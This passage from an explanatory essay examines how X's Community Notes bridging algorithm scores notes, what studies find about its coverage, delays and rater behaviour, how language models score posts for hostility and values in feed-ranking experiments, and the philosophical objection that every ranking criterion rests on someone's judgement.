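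In the example, let the overall mean be 0.5, every rater's leniency 0, the larger side's viewpoint +1 and the smaller side's −1. If note A has a viewpoint of 0.4 and a score of 0, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the larger side and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the smaller one, as in the table. Note B needs a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.15 to get 0.65 from both sides. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that even a very large coalition adds little to a note's score this way, because the viewpoint term absorbs its support.

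The software chooses all these numbers together. It looks for the values that make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (mean² + leniency² + score²) + 0.03 × (rater's viewpoint² + note's viewpoint²)

The last two parts penalize large values, which makes it harder for a note to get a high score. Raising a prediction by 0.4 through the note's score adds a penalty of 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.024. For a rater whose viewpoint is 1, raising it by the same amount through the note's viewpoint adds only 0.0048. So the model attributes approval to politics where it can, and raises a note's score only when politics can't explain the approval.

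X displays a note if its score is at least 0.40. A note that scores −0.08 or below counts as "not helpful", and one that scores in between "needs more ratings". With the simplified numbers above, a note would need 90 per cent approval from both sides to be displayed, so X would show none of the three. The real penalties pull all values towards zero, so the exact approval a note needs varies.

The 2022 version counted only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had made at least ten. The software ran the calculation twice. After the first pass, it excluded raters who had agreed with the provisional results less than two-thirds of the time, as well as people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of all raters. They exclude careless raters, but they can also exclude someone who was right when most others were wrong. X now uses several versions of the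 model for different regions and topics, and it usually locks a note's status after two weeks.

Bridging can be used for more than notes. Wojcik and colleagues mention a leaderboard of Twitter users whose tweets were liked by members of both US parties. They also mention Polis, an online consultation tool that sorts participants into opinion groups and highlights statements that all the groups support. In the flood example, a bridging score would probably move the boil-water notice up the ranking, since neither party has much reason to object to it, and move the column blaming the council down.

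### Notes A and C

No adjustment to the formula can separate note A from note C, because the formula uses only the ratings, and both notes have the same ratings. To tell them apart, someone would have to open the links and check.

DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a real case like note C. A rumour about votes for the candidate Spencer Pratt spread on X, and raters couldn't agree on a note about it. DiResta argues that the evidence was unambiguous. County records contradicted the rumour, the Associated Press had explained how its results feed worked, and a federal prosecutor had looked and found nothing. Here "no consensus" meant only that the raters were divided, though it sounds like a finding that the facts are unclear.

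Bridging also doesn't correct mistakes that both sides share. In terms of the jury theorem, it removes only shared political error, and only along one line of disagreement. When the Birdwatch researchers tried a second viewpoint number for each person, predictions barely improved, and X still uses one number per person. A single number may work better in a country with two parties than in an argument where people divide one way over religion and another over money.

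### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested bridging on Twitter users who were not in the Birdwatch programme. One random group saw a tweet that volunteers had marked as potentially misleading. Another saw the same tweet with a note. Both groups said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim, and a third group judged how helpful the notes were.

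The December 2021 survey had 7,387 participants and used 38 notes. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule were 22 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading claim, and people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41 per cent less likely. Republicans rated the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more favourably than the other notes, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more favourably.

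But the researchers also used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is. The better estimate comes from April 2022, when they tested the chosen algorithm on new notes with 15,935 participants. They found a reduction of about 26 per cent in agreement with the claims, equivalent to a drop from 50 people in 100 to about 37. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The April survey didn't include notes chosen by the old rule, so the researchers couldn't use it to confirm how much better bridging was.

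In a separate randomized test during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes on tweets were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet those tweets. This is stronger evidence than survey answers because nobody had asked these people to pay attention.

However, the notes made no significant difference when the researchers asked people whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether they agreed with its claim. The researchers suggest that some people accept that a factual claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because it expresses a larger truth. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and a sceptic could just as well conclude that notes change people's minds less than the 26 per cent implies.

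In the experiments, a note counts as informative if it changes what people believe about the tweet's claim. A persuasive but inaccurate note would also pass that test, so evidence about accuracy has to come from elsewhere. The best available evidence concerns notes about COVID-19. Medical professionals judged 97 per cent of 205 notes accurate, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that 49 per cent of the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and only 7 per cent cited sources of low credibility. That is a very good result, but volunteers writing about vaccines have an unusually large literature to cite. The result also doesn't cover accurate notes that X never displayed.

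### How many notes appear, and how late

Most notes never appear. In an update of their paper, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count 2.75 million notes up to June 2026. Of those written since the start of 2024, 9.4 per cent had "helpful" status and 87.1 per cent still needed more ratings. The helpful share has mostly fallen since May 2024. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher 11.5 per cent, but that figure includes notes that raters agreed to reject.

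These figures don't measure the share of false posts that X corrects. Some notes are bad, some duplicate others, and many only argue that a post needs no note, which X doesn't display. The figures also leave out posts on which nobody wrote a note. The share of notes rated helpful varies a lot between languages. Stewart and colleagues found that it was 24 per cent in Serbian but only 6 per cent in Polish, and that no notes were rated helpful in 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes.

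A more useful measure is how often an accurate note exists but isn't shown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse and misinformation, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election. Fortune (2024) reports that on 209 of them, or 74 per cent, X's users did not see the accurate note that volunteers had written. Keith Coleman of X replied that the notes' quality makes them effective. In Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*, he cites studies in which posts with notes were 60 per cent less likely to be shared and their authors deleted them 80 per cent more often. His point is reasonable, but it doesn't address the 209 posts whose notes weren't shown. The Center is hardly neutral either, since X has sued it.

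European fact-checkers found a similar gap. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* reports that only 11.7 per cent of the posts these fact-checkers had flagged on X in 2024 had a note or a similar warning, and 68.8 per cent showed no sign of action. Science Feedback is a fact-checker, so it has an interest in showing that volunteers can't replace professionals.

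Notes that do appear are usually late. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the median time to a post's first helpful note was 15.3 hours, and a few very late notes raised the average to 65.7 hours. The rating stage alone took a median of 6.2 hours. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites a half-life of about six hours for reposts on X. If reposting halves every six hours, about 83 per cent of a post's reposts have happened after 15.3 hours. A note on the bystander's flood video would probably arrive the next morning, when everyone in town could see whether the bridge was standing.

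### The raters

A displayed note can also disappear, because people continue to rate it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes with ratings up to July 2024. X had displayed 43,782 of them, of which 13,202 (30.2 per cent) later lost their helpful status. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by verified users with many followers. They also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones.

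To find out why, Chuai and colleagues compared ratings from the four hours before and after a note appeared. The number of ratings rose by 39 per cent as soon as the note appeared. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more favourable, while raters whose past ratings were opposed to the writer's became less favourable. The opposed raters supplied only 7.9 per cent of the ratings, but when the researchers ran X's algorithm without their ratings, the scores of the vanished notes rose more than those of other notes.

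The researchers conclude that partisan rating, rather than poor quality, explains much of the loss of displayed notes. This is plausible, particularly since the hostile raters were harder on notes that cited high-quality sources. But leaving out people who dislike a note will nearly always raise its score, and the researchers didn't check each vanished note for accuracy. Some losses are probably due to chance. X displays a note when its score first passes 0.40, so some notes will pass because of a lucky run of early ratings, then drop back as more ratings come in.

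The people who rate most have a lot of influence. Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters gave roughly four-fifths of the ratings. The most active tenth also had the most partisan rating records, which tilted towards Republicans. When the researchers removed the ten most active people and recalculated the results, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3 per cent, fell below the threshold. Removing any large block of ratings would have some effect, so the 3 per cent doesn't measure political bias, but it is a lot for ten people in a system meant to reflect a crowd. Writing is also concentrated. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 1 per cent of authors have written 36 per cent of the helpful notes since 2024.

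Coordinated groups can also exploit the system. Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, showed in simulations that such a group could fake agreement and push some low-scoring notes over the threshold. They studied only the core formula, without X's other protections, and say X has since added countermeasures.

Bertani and colleagues asked whether bridging changed how people rate. They compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after Twitter switched to bridging at the end of February 2022, a change it had announced to raters in a banner. After the switch, people criticized one another more, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32 to 39 per cent. But their criticism followed party lines less predictably, and a measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

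The same pattern appeared among contributors who were active in both periods, so new members alone don't explain it. But the programme was also growing and changing in other ways at the time, and there was no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from bridging. It is also unclear whether the notes improved. Ten independent judges gave 80 notes from the later period a higher average mark than 80 from the earlier one (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

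The researchers suggest that X's rules may have encouraged the negative ratings. New members earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final result, and rejecting a note for an obvious flaw is easier than checking its sources. A member who rates to earn this right is partly predicting what other raters will say, which adds little to what the crowd knows about the note.

### Where the facts come from

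Raters can agree only on evidence that somebody has already gathered. Stewart and colleagues looked for links to professional fact-checkers in 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. Only 3.2 per cent of the notes had one, but 12.7 per cent of those were rated helpful, compared with 8.1 per cent of the rest. The links may not explain the difference, since people who cite fact-checkers may write better notes or choose claims that are easier to settle. Among Italian notes, 11.2 per cent cited a fact-checker, and these were rated helpful slightly less often than average.

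The 3.2 per cent figure suggests that volunteers mostly work without fact-checkers, but it counts only direct links, and a news story cited in a note may rest on a fact-checker's work. Volunteers also depend heavily on news media and Wikipedia. If the organizations that phone officials and request documents run out of money, volunteers will have less to cite, even if the rating system works well.

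A poorly sourced note can do harm before raters have finished evaluating it. Columbia Journalism Review describes an incorrect note about protest footage shown by the television network MSNBC. A screenshot of the note circulated before the raters were done and led to public accusations that MSNBC had manipulated its coverage. X now also accepts notes written by AI, which could increase the number of drafts much faster than the number of careful raters.

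### NewsGuard's count and Meta's version

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes how NewsGuard made the most recent count. On 19 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, NewsGuard reviewed 189 posts that repeated false election claims from its database. A day later, 13 of them, or 6.9 per cent, had a note. One post without a note had been up for more than seven months and had over 270,000 views. It presented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Dallas County as proof of fraud.

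The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes NewsGuard as saying that X failed to flag 93.1 per cent of false claims. The figure refers to posts, and several posts can repeat one claim. NewsGuard did not draw the posts at random from all false posts on X, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole platform. The count also combines posts on which nobody had proposed a note with posts on which raters had failed to agree, and only the second group is evidence against bridging. In an earlier study, NewsGuard found notes on 32 per cent of 250 popular posts with false claims about the war between Israel and Hamas in October 2023, but it chose those posts differently, so the two figures don't show a decline.

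NewsGuard sells ratings of publishers, a rival method, so it benefits when crowds look unreliable. Its joint chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, had told The Spokesman-Review in 2024 that crowdsourcing was unlikely to work for news that people interpret along tribal lines. But anyone can check whether a post carries a note, and the count is in line with what researchers have found using X's own data.

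Meta decided to end its fact-checking programme in the United States and in 2025 introduced a system there modelled on X's. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had warned in March 2026 that notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. The Board's opinion carries some weight because it goes against the policy of the company that funds the Board. Evidence from X also supports the warning, especially on delays, political claims and languages with few volunteers.

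Comparing Meta's count of notes with its count of fact-check labels is misleading, although it seems to support the Board even more strongly. Meta's users have seen about 900 published notes, while its fact-checking programme labelled 35 million posts, nearly 39,000 times as many. But the notes are texts that volunteers wrote, whereas software applied the labels, and a single fact-check can lead to labels on thousands of posts that repeat the same claim. If each fact-check produced 5,000 labels, for instance, the 35 million labels would come from 7,000 fact-checks, about eight times the number of notes. A fair comparison would set fact-checks against notes, or labelled posts against posts with notes, for the same countries and months.

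### Does a correction have to be believed?

The obvious objection is that agreement is not the same as truth. Note C is correct but stays hidden, and a false note that appealed to both sides would be shown. Defenders of bridging can reply that a correction is useless if the people who need it don't believe it. Wojcik and colleagues mention a 2019 survey in which about 70 per cent of Republicans thought that fact-checkers favoured one side. But according to research that Nudo and colleagues cite, people across the political spectrum generally consider community notes more trustworthy than labels from outside fact-checkers.

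The reply is a good argument for using agreement to choose between accurate notes. If two notes both correct the rumour about the Los Angeles votes, but one sneers at Pratt's supporters, X should show the other. The reply is a weaker argument for showing nothing when the only accurate note is unpopular. Suppose 80 people believe the rumour and note C would convince 8 of them. A better-worded note might convince 20, but if nobody has written one, hiding C leaves all 80 believing something false. People may also learn from a note they mark as unhelpful, since the rating records whether they liked the note and not whether it changed their mind.

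However, each note that one party sees as an insult may make its supporters trust the next note less, and a system that lost half its audience would correct very little. The size of this effect matters a great deal, but we can't estimate it from the Birdwatch experiments, because they showed people notes the algorithm already favoured and did not follow those people for months afterwards.

Chuai and colleagues propose that volunteers handle most posts while professional fact-checkers take the lead on political and other high-stakes claims. Note C could then be shown despite the raters who reject it. But this would also bring back professional fact-checkers, whom a large share of Republicans distrust, on the subjects where that distrust is strongest.

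## Scoring posts against written values with language models

Volunteers usually fail to agree on a note, and when they do agree, it often takes hours. A language model can score a post within seconds after it appears, once someone has written down what it should look for. Researchers have used such scores to rank posts by values that clicks don't measure, such as respect for political opponents or care for other people. They define the value in writing, have a model score posts against the definition, compare the scores with human labels, and add the scores to the ranking formula.

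### From a survey question to a score

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that several later teams adapted. It starts from eight attitudes that political scientists consider harmful to democracy, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and distrust of people in general. Political scientists measure these attitudes by surveying people. A post has no attitudes, so the team chose to rate how far it would promote each attitude in its readers.

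Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand, scoring each post from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong) on each of eight attitudes, so totals could range from 8 to 24. Their agreement was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. They then turned their instructions into prompts for GPT-4, refined the prompts on 205 posts and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's totals correlated with the human totals at 0.75.

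Agreement on the individual attitudes varied much more than the total suggests. Alpha was 0.81 for dislike of opponents but −0.09 for support for undemocratic practices, slightly worse than chance. Simple accuracy can hide poor agreement when an attitude is rare. On support for undemocratic candidates, GPT-4 gave the same rating as the humans for 97.5 per cent of the posts, but the humans had marked that attitude absent in about 99 per cent of them, so a program that always answered "absent" would have done better.

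In its simplest form, the last step looks like this:

New score = old score − *w* × hostility

where *w* is the weight the designer gives to avoiding hostility.

### Two wordings of "hostility"

Jia and colleagues scored dislike of opponents from 1 to 3. A post got 1 if it had neither partisan name-calling nor "emotion or exaggeration", 2 if it had one of them, and 3 if it had both. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used the same eight attitudes but asked the model a yes-or-no question, and defined this attitude as "dislike for opposing partisans". Both wordings are reasonable. The table applies them literally to three invented posts.

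| Post | Name-calling, emotion or exaggeration | Dislike for opposing partisans |
|---|---|---|
| "This council has left the WHOLE TOWN to drown!" | 2 | No |
| "I've stopped inviting neighbours who vote for the other party. I don't care for them." | 1 | Yes |
| "Those clowns in the other party want us all dead!" | 3 | Yes |

The first post is furious but has nothing to do with party supporters, and the second is calm but quite unfriendly. The angry column in the flood example resembles the first post. With equal weights, the column scored 0.66 and the unverified video scored 0.59. Suppose the ratings 1, 2 and 3 become hostility scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and *w* is 0.2. The column then loses 0.10 under the first wording, which puts it below the video, but loses nothing under the second.

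Some of the other definitions are broader than their names suggest. Under Piccardi and colleagues' definition, a post could count as a "biased evaluation of politicized facts" just for discussing a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", which would cover nearly every opinion column. Jia's instructions allowed a post to get 2 out of 3 for supporting undemocratic practices because it contained name-calling or strong emotion, even if it supported no such practice. GPT-4 may have done so badly on that attitude because it followed the rule literally while the two humans used common sense.

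### Experiments in which researchers chose the value

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues showed about 1,200 American partisans 60 political posts each on an imitation social network, and ranked the posts differently for different groups. Another 202 people saw no feed. Everyone then rated their feelings towards the other party. The table shows how each group's animosity differed from that of people who saw an engagement-based feed, in points on the rating scale.

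| Feed | Difference in animosity |
|---|---|
| Hostile posts at the bottom | −4.97 |
| Hostile posts replaced | −4.48 |
| Hostile posts behind a warning | −3.21 |
| Newest first | −4.82 |
| Balanced between left and right | −0.95 |
| No feed at all | −8.07 |

The differences for warnings and for the balanced feed could be due to chance. The chronological feed did as well as demoting hostile posts, without using any definition of hostility. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that engagement ranking may be the biggest problem. They still defend the scoring method, arguing that platforms want to keep some control over the order of posts. The warnings also made participants more likely to see a threat to free speech. Demotion did not, probably because readers can't see that a post has moved.

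In a second experiment with 558 people, demoting posts based on GPT-4's scores lowered animosity by 5.5 points, and demoting them based on the researchers' ratings lowered it by 5.9. The model's scores were therefore a good substitute for the researchers' ratings. But participants read for only a few minutes, the feed contained only political posts, and the effect came mainly from people with weak party loyalties.

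Piccardi's team applied the method to people's own feeds on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint. The ten-day study, which left feeds unchanged for the first three days, had 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who completed it. A browser extension intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before the page displayed it. One model picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 answered the eight questions about each. Posts with at least four "yes" answers counted as hostile. In one experiment the extension moved hostile posts down the feed, and in a parallel experiment it inserted extra hostile posts. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unchanged.

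| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The last four rows use scales of 0 to 100. Warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, so the extension alone can't easily explain the result. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. Piccardi and colleagues equate a change of about two degrees with three years of growing hostility between American partisans, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The differences in anger and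 sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

The researchers found no significant loss of engagement either. People shown fewer hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in their control group. The study was too small to distinguish that difference from chance, but a platform would care a great deal about losing a tenth of its users' time.

The threshold of four is also a choice. Four of the attitudes (dislike of opponents, distrust of people, avoidance of opponents and biased evaluation of facts) tended to occur together, so a post could cross the threshold without supporting violence, undemocratic practices or undemocratic candidates. The model put 34 per cent of political posts in Republicans' feeds over the threshold and 29 per cent in Democrats' feeds. The gap may come from the posts, the definitions or GPT-3.5, and the experiment wasn't designed to find out which.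 If the model took longer than eight seconds to answer a question, the software recorded that attitude as absent, a default similar to the 0.5 the engineers gave the unchecked flood video.

A longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), produced smaller effects. It changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, all of which used language-model classifiers. In one alternative, a model predicted whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, which amounts to bridging without human raters.

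Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Only two reduced polarization significantly on their own. One raised compassionate or curious posts and lowered insulting ones. The other inserted news from 95 credible outlets, so it relied on source ratings as well. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The experiment can't determine how much enjoyment is worth giving up for a given reduction in polarization.

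### Letting readers set the weights

Other researchers leave the choice of values to the reader. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's nineteen basic values, which range from caring and tolerance to power and wealth. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 6 how strongly a post expresses each value, and the reader sets a weight for each value with a slider between −1 and 1. The post's score is a weighted sum, like X's, but of these ratings instead of predicted actions. Tied posts keep the order X gave them.

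Suppose a resident of the flooded town sets "societal security" to 1, "caring" to 0.5 and everything else to 0. If the boil-water notice is rated 5 for security and 2 for caring, its score is (1 × 5) + (0.5 × 2) = 6. The video of the bridge could easily get the same ratings, since the model rates the values a post expresses and doesn't check whether the bridge is standing. X's original order would break the tie, and the video would probably come first because it is eight times as likely to be clicked.

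The researchers tested whether 141 people could recognize which of two unlabelled versions of their own feed was ranked by a single value they held strongly. The other version followed X's order. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials. In a second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They picked the right feed 72.6 per cent of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5 per cent if they had moved more.

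Guessing alone would give 50 per cent correct. If people either recognized a feed or guessed, a score of 76.1 per cent means they recognized it in about 52 per cent of trials, and a score of 61.5 per cent means they did so in only 23 per cent. Some values were much easier to spot than others. Participants correctly identified "caring" in 90 per cent of trials but "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting people, in 47 per cent. The trials tested whether people could recognize a feed, not whether they preferred it.

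The 47 people who could move all the sliders mostly asked for more care for others, equality and nature, along with more independent thought and novelty. They boosted achievement, power and wealth less. Their settings correlated modestly with their own values as measured by a questionnaire (0.39 on average), which isn't surprising, since a person can value tradition without wanting to read about it. The resulting order of posts had almost no relation to X's, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

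Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, gave readers more values to choose from. They collected 145 values from six published lists and removed those that a model couldn't detect in a single post, such as "diversity of content", which left 111. They then ran the model on posts from 100 people's X feeds and merged any two values whose scores correlated at 0.6 or more, keeping whichever came first, which left 78. But two values can appear in the same posts and still be different. If compassion usually appears in posts about grief, for example, a reader who wants less grief may lose the compassion too.

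Twelve people used Alexandria on their own feeds. In interviews, they appreciated the control and said they had become more aware of the values in what they read. Another 257 people re-ranked their feeds with either the full library or one of the six lists, and those with the full library could express what they wanted more precisely. So readers wanted more choice than one theory of values provides, although the slider experiment suggests that they have trouble seeing the effect of several choices at once.

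### Interviews and reminders

Readers can also describe a feed in their own words, but they tend to leave things out. Someone who asks for funny posts may not have thought about how much sarcasm they will accept. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe an ideal feed for Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. A language model then interviewed one of two groups about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of posts that would help or spoil it. The other group got similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone.

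Of the people the model interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed based on their interview, 29 per cent preferred the feed based on their first description, and 23 per cent were neutral. In the other group, opinion was split almost evenly. The interviews helped most when people had left something specific out of their first description. But the model also suggested directions and gave examples during the interviews, so some of the stated preferences may have been suggestions that people were happy to accept.

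*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an extension for YouTube Shorts that tries to learn viewers' preferences while they watch. Viewers can ask for more or less of something, and the extension drafts a list of what that covers and asks them about videos it can't classify. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding such clips. It also sends YouTube simulated viewing signals, so that YouTube's own algorithm learns from behaviour the viewer approves of but didn't perform.

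Over ten days, people with Compass wanted to see 49.3 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3 per cent for a group that had to start every adjustment themselves. Only fifteen people took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times, while the comparison group did so 0.14 times and often forgot the system existed, which fairly clearly explains the difference. Any ranking that depends on stated preferences will have this problem, because few people want to keep adjusting a feed they opened to relax.

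### Language models as judges of credibility

A platform can also use a language model to judge sources. The three models in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* identified most of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but ranking all outlets is harder than picking out the worst. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the harder task. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings.

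Models trained on much the same text could well share a bias, so checking one model's ratings against another's adds less than it seems to. Yang and Menczer also found that, by default, all the models rated American outlets with a liberal bias. When they told a model to answer as a supporter of one party, its ratings shifted towards that side. A short phrase in the prompt can change which publishers a ranking system treats as reliable, and readers would normally never see the prompt.

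### When the reader gets an answer and no list

AI assistants and search summaries also choose sources, but they combine them into one answer. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), Yang examined about 65,000 responses from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. The responses contained more than 366,000 citations, 9 per cent of them to news sources. Each company's systems favoured different outlets, but all of them concentrated their news citations on a few outlets and leaned towards liberal ones. They rarely cited outlets with low credibility ratings. Users' satisfaction did not depend significantly on the quality or politics of the news sources cited, so a company that trained its assistant on user satisfaction would have little reason to make it cite better ones.

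A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages may not hold for current assistants.

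The form of the answer matters whatever the percentages are now. In a list, the boil-water notice can rank fourth and a careful resident may still find it. If an assistant answers "is the tap water safe" from the agency report and two other articles, the notice is absent, and nothing on the screen shows that a better source existed. Selection then works as a cutoff, and the fourth-ranked source gets no readers. The resident can follow the citations, but they lead only to sources the assistant chose.

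### What a written definition leaves open

A written definition is easier to dispute than a reply weight. Anyone who thinks "dislike for opposing partisans" is the wrong target can say why and propose different wording. They can also dispute the weight and the threshold if the designer publishes them. Jia and colleagues argue that engagement-based feeds already contain values and that their method makes such values explicit. They acknowledge that the method doesn't determine which values to use or who should choose them.

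But a four-word definition can't cover every case. The model still has to distinguish dislike of a party's voters from criticism of its policies, and to recognize sarcasm. How it does so depends on its training, which the feed's designers usually didn't carry out and can't inspect. If a company replaces the model and keeps the definition, many posts may get different scores. Designers would have to repeat the comparison with human labels after each replacement to notice the change.

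The human labels also contain judgements. Alexandria compared its model with the average of five people's ratings, and Jahanbakhsh's team also used averages. In both cases the model came closer to the average than a typical person did. This is useful evidence, but beating a typical person is easier when people disagree. Suppose five people rate a post 0, 0, 3, 6 and 6 for tolerance. A model that answers 3 matches the average, although two people saw no tolerance in the post and two saw a great deal. And if all five misread a dialect as aggressive, a model that makes the same mistake will also match their average.

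A hostility score also cannot show whether the hostility is deserved. Jia and colleagues point out that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice. If the council ignored three warnings about the bridge, the columnist has good reason to be furious, and demoting the column protects readers' mood but also shields the council from criticism. A less scrupulous columnist could learn the definition of hostility and lower the score by deleting the word "clowns" while still expressing contempt.

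## The objection that every criterion is someone's judgement

Somebody has to decide whether the columnist's anger at the council is a reason to demote the column. Critics of ranking systems argue that every other criterion also depends on someone's judgement, since a system counts clicks, links, verdicts or votes only because a person thought they should count. We can set out the argument in five premises.

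1. A ranking system has to put some items above others.
2. To do this it needs a property to rank by, a proxy for that property, thresholds for acting, and decisions about single items that don't clearly fit.
3. The facts about the items do not settle these choices by themselves.
4. People therefore settle them, and other people could reasonably have chosen differently.
5. Different choices favour different authors and readers.

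The conclusion is that every ranking favours some people over others because of somebody's judgement.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Facts alone can't show that a feed should protect residents' health instead of entertaining them. But once a designer has chosen health, the facts are almost enough to show that the boil-water notice belongs at the top. The table shows how far evidence can settle each kind of choice.

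| Choice | Example after the flood | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Rank by danger to residents' health | Arguments about what the feed is for |
| Proxy | Treat official accounts as the best guide to danger | Official notices that turned out to be late or wrong |
| Threshold | Demote a rumour if it is 90 per cent likely to be false | The harm done by rumours left in place and by true posts demoted |
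| Single case | Treat a post from a water engineer's private account as official | The authority's answer when someone asks |

### Search engines and the Santorum case

Introna and Nissenbaum made an early statement of the objection in *Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted in 2007). They argued that search engines raise political as well as technical questions, because they systematically give prominence to some sites and exclude others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. The web then had some 800 million pages, according to an estimate quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, and the computer scientists Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles found in 1999 that no search engine covered more than about 16 per cent of it. Sites could be excluded by accident because software that discovers pages by following links will miss a page that nobody links to.

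The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie made a similar argument about feeds and recommendation systems. In *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014), he pointed out that there is no independent measure of relevance, so engineers adjust the software until the results look right to them.

Gillespie (2017) examines a campaign by the columnist Dan Savage to give the surname of Rick Santorum, a US senator, an obscene new meaning. Savage's definition topped Google's results for the name for nearly a decade, then dropped during the 2012 contest for the Republican presidential nomination, possibly because of changes to Google's algorithm. Gillespie argues that search engines have to distinguish real public interest from tactical efforts to imitate it, and that this distinction is implicitly political. Savage's supporters really did create and visit the links, so a rule against fake links wouldn't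 have settled whether the campaign counted as real public interest.

*Does Google shape what we know?* disputes Introna and Nissenbaum's view, arguing that search engines only channel attention and that users determine the outcome. This is partly right about PageRank, since people across the web make the links it counts. But engineers chose to count links, and they decide which ones to exclude as suspicious.

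### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers have discussed a more general version of the objection since antiquity. We need a reliable test to pick out the accurate posts, but we can't find out whether a test is reliable unless we already know which posts are accurate. In his 1973 lecture *The Problem of the Criterion*, Roderick Chisholm separated the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know something. People he called methodists start with a general test and use it to judge particular beliefs. Particularists start with things they are sure they know, such as that they have hands, and work out a test from those. Sceptics say that we can't answer either question without first answering the other. Chisholm sided with the particularists and admitted that he could do so only by assuming what the sceptics deny.

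NewsGuard works like a methodist when it applies nine fixed criteria to a website. Google's engineers work more like particularists when they fit a curve to pages that raters have already judged. Many designers go back and forth between the two approaches, as Jia's team did when it refined its prompts for GPT-4.

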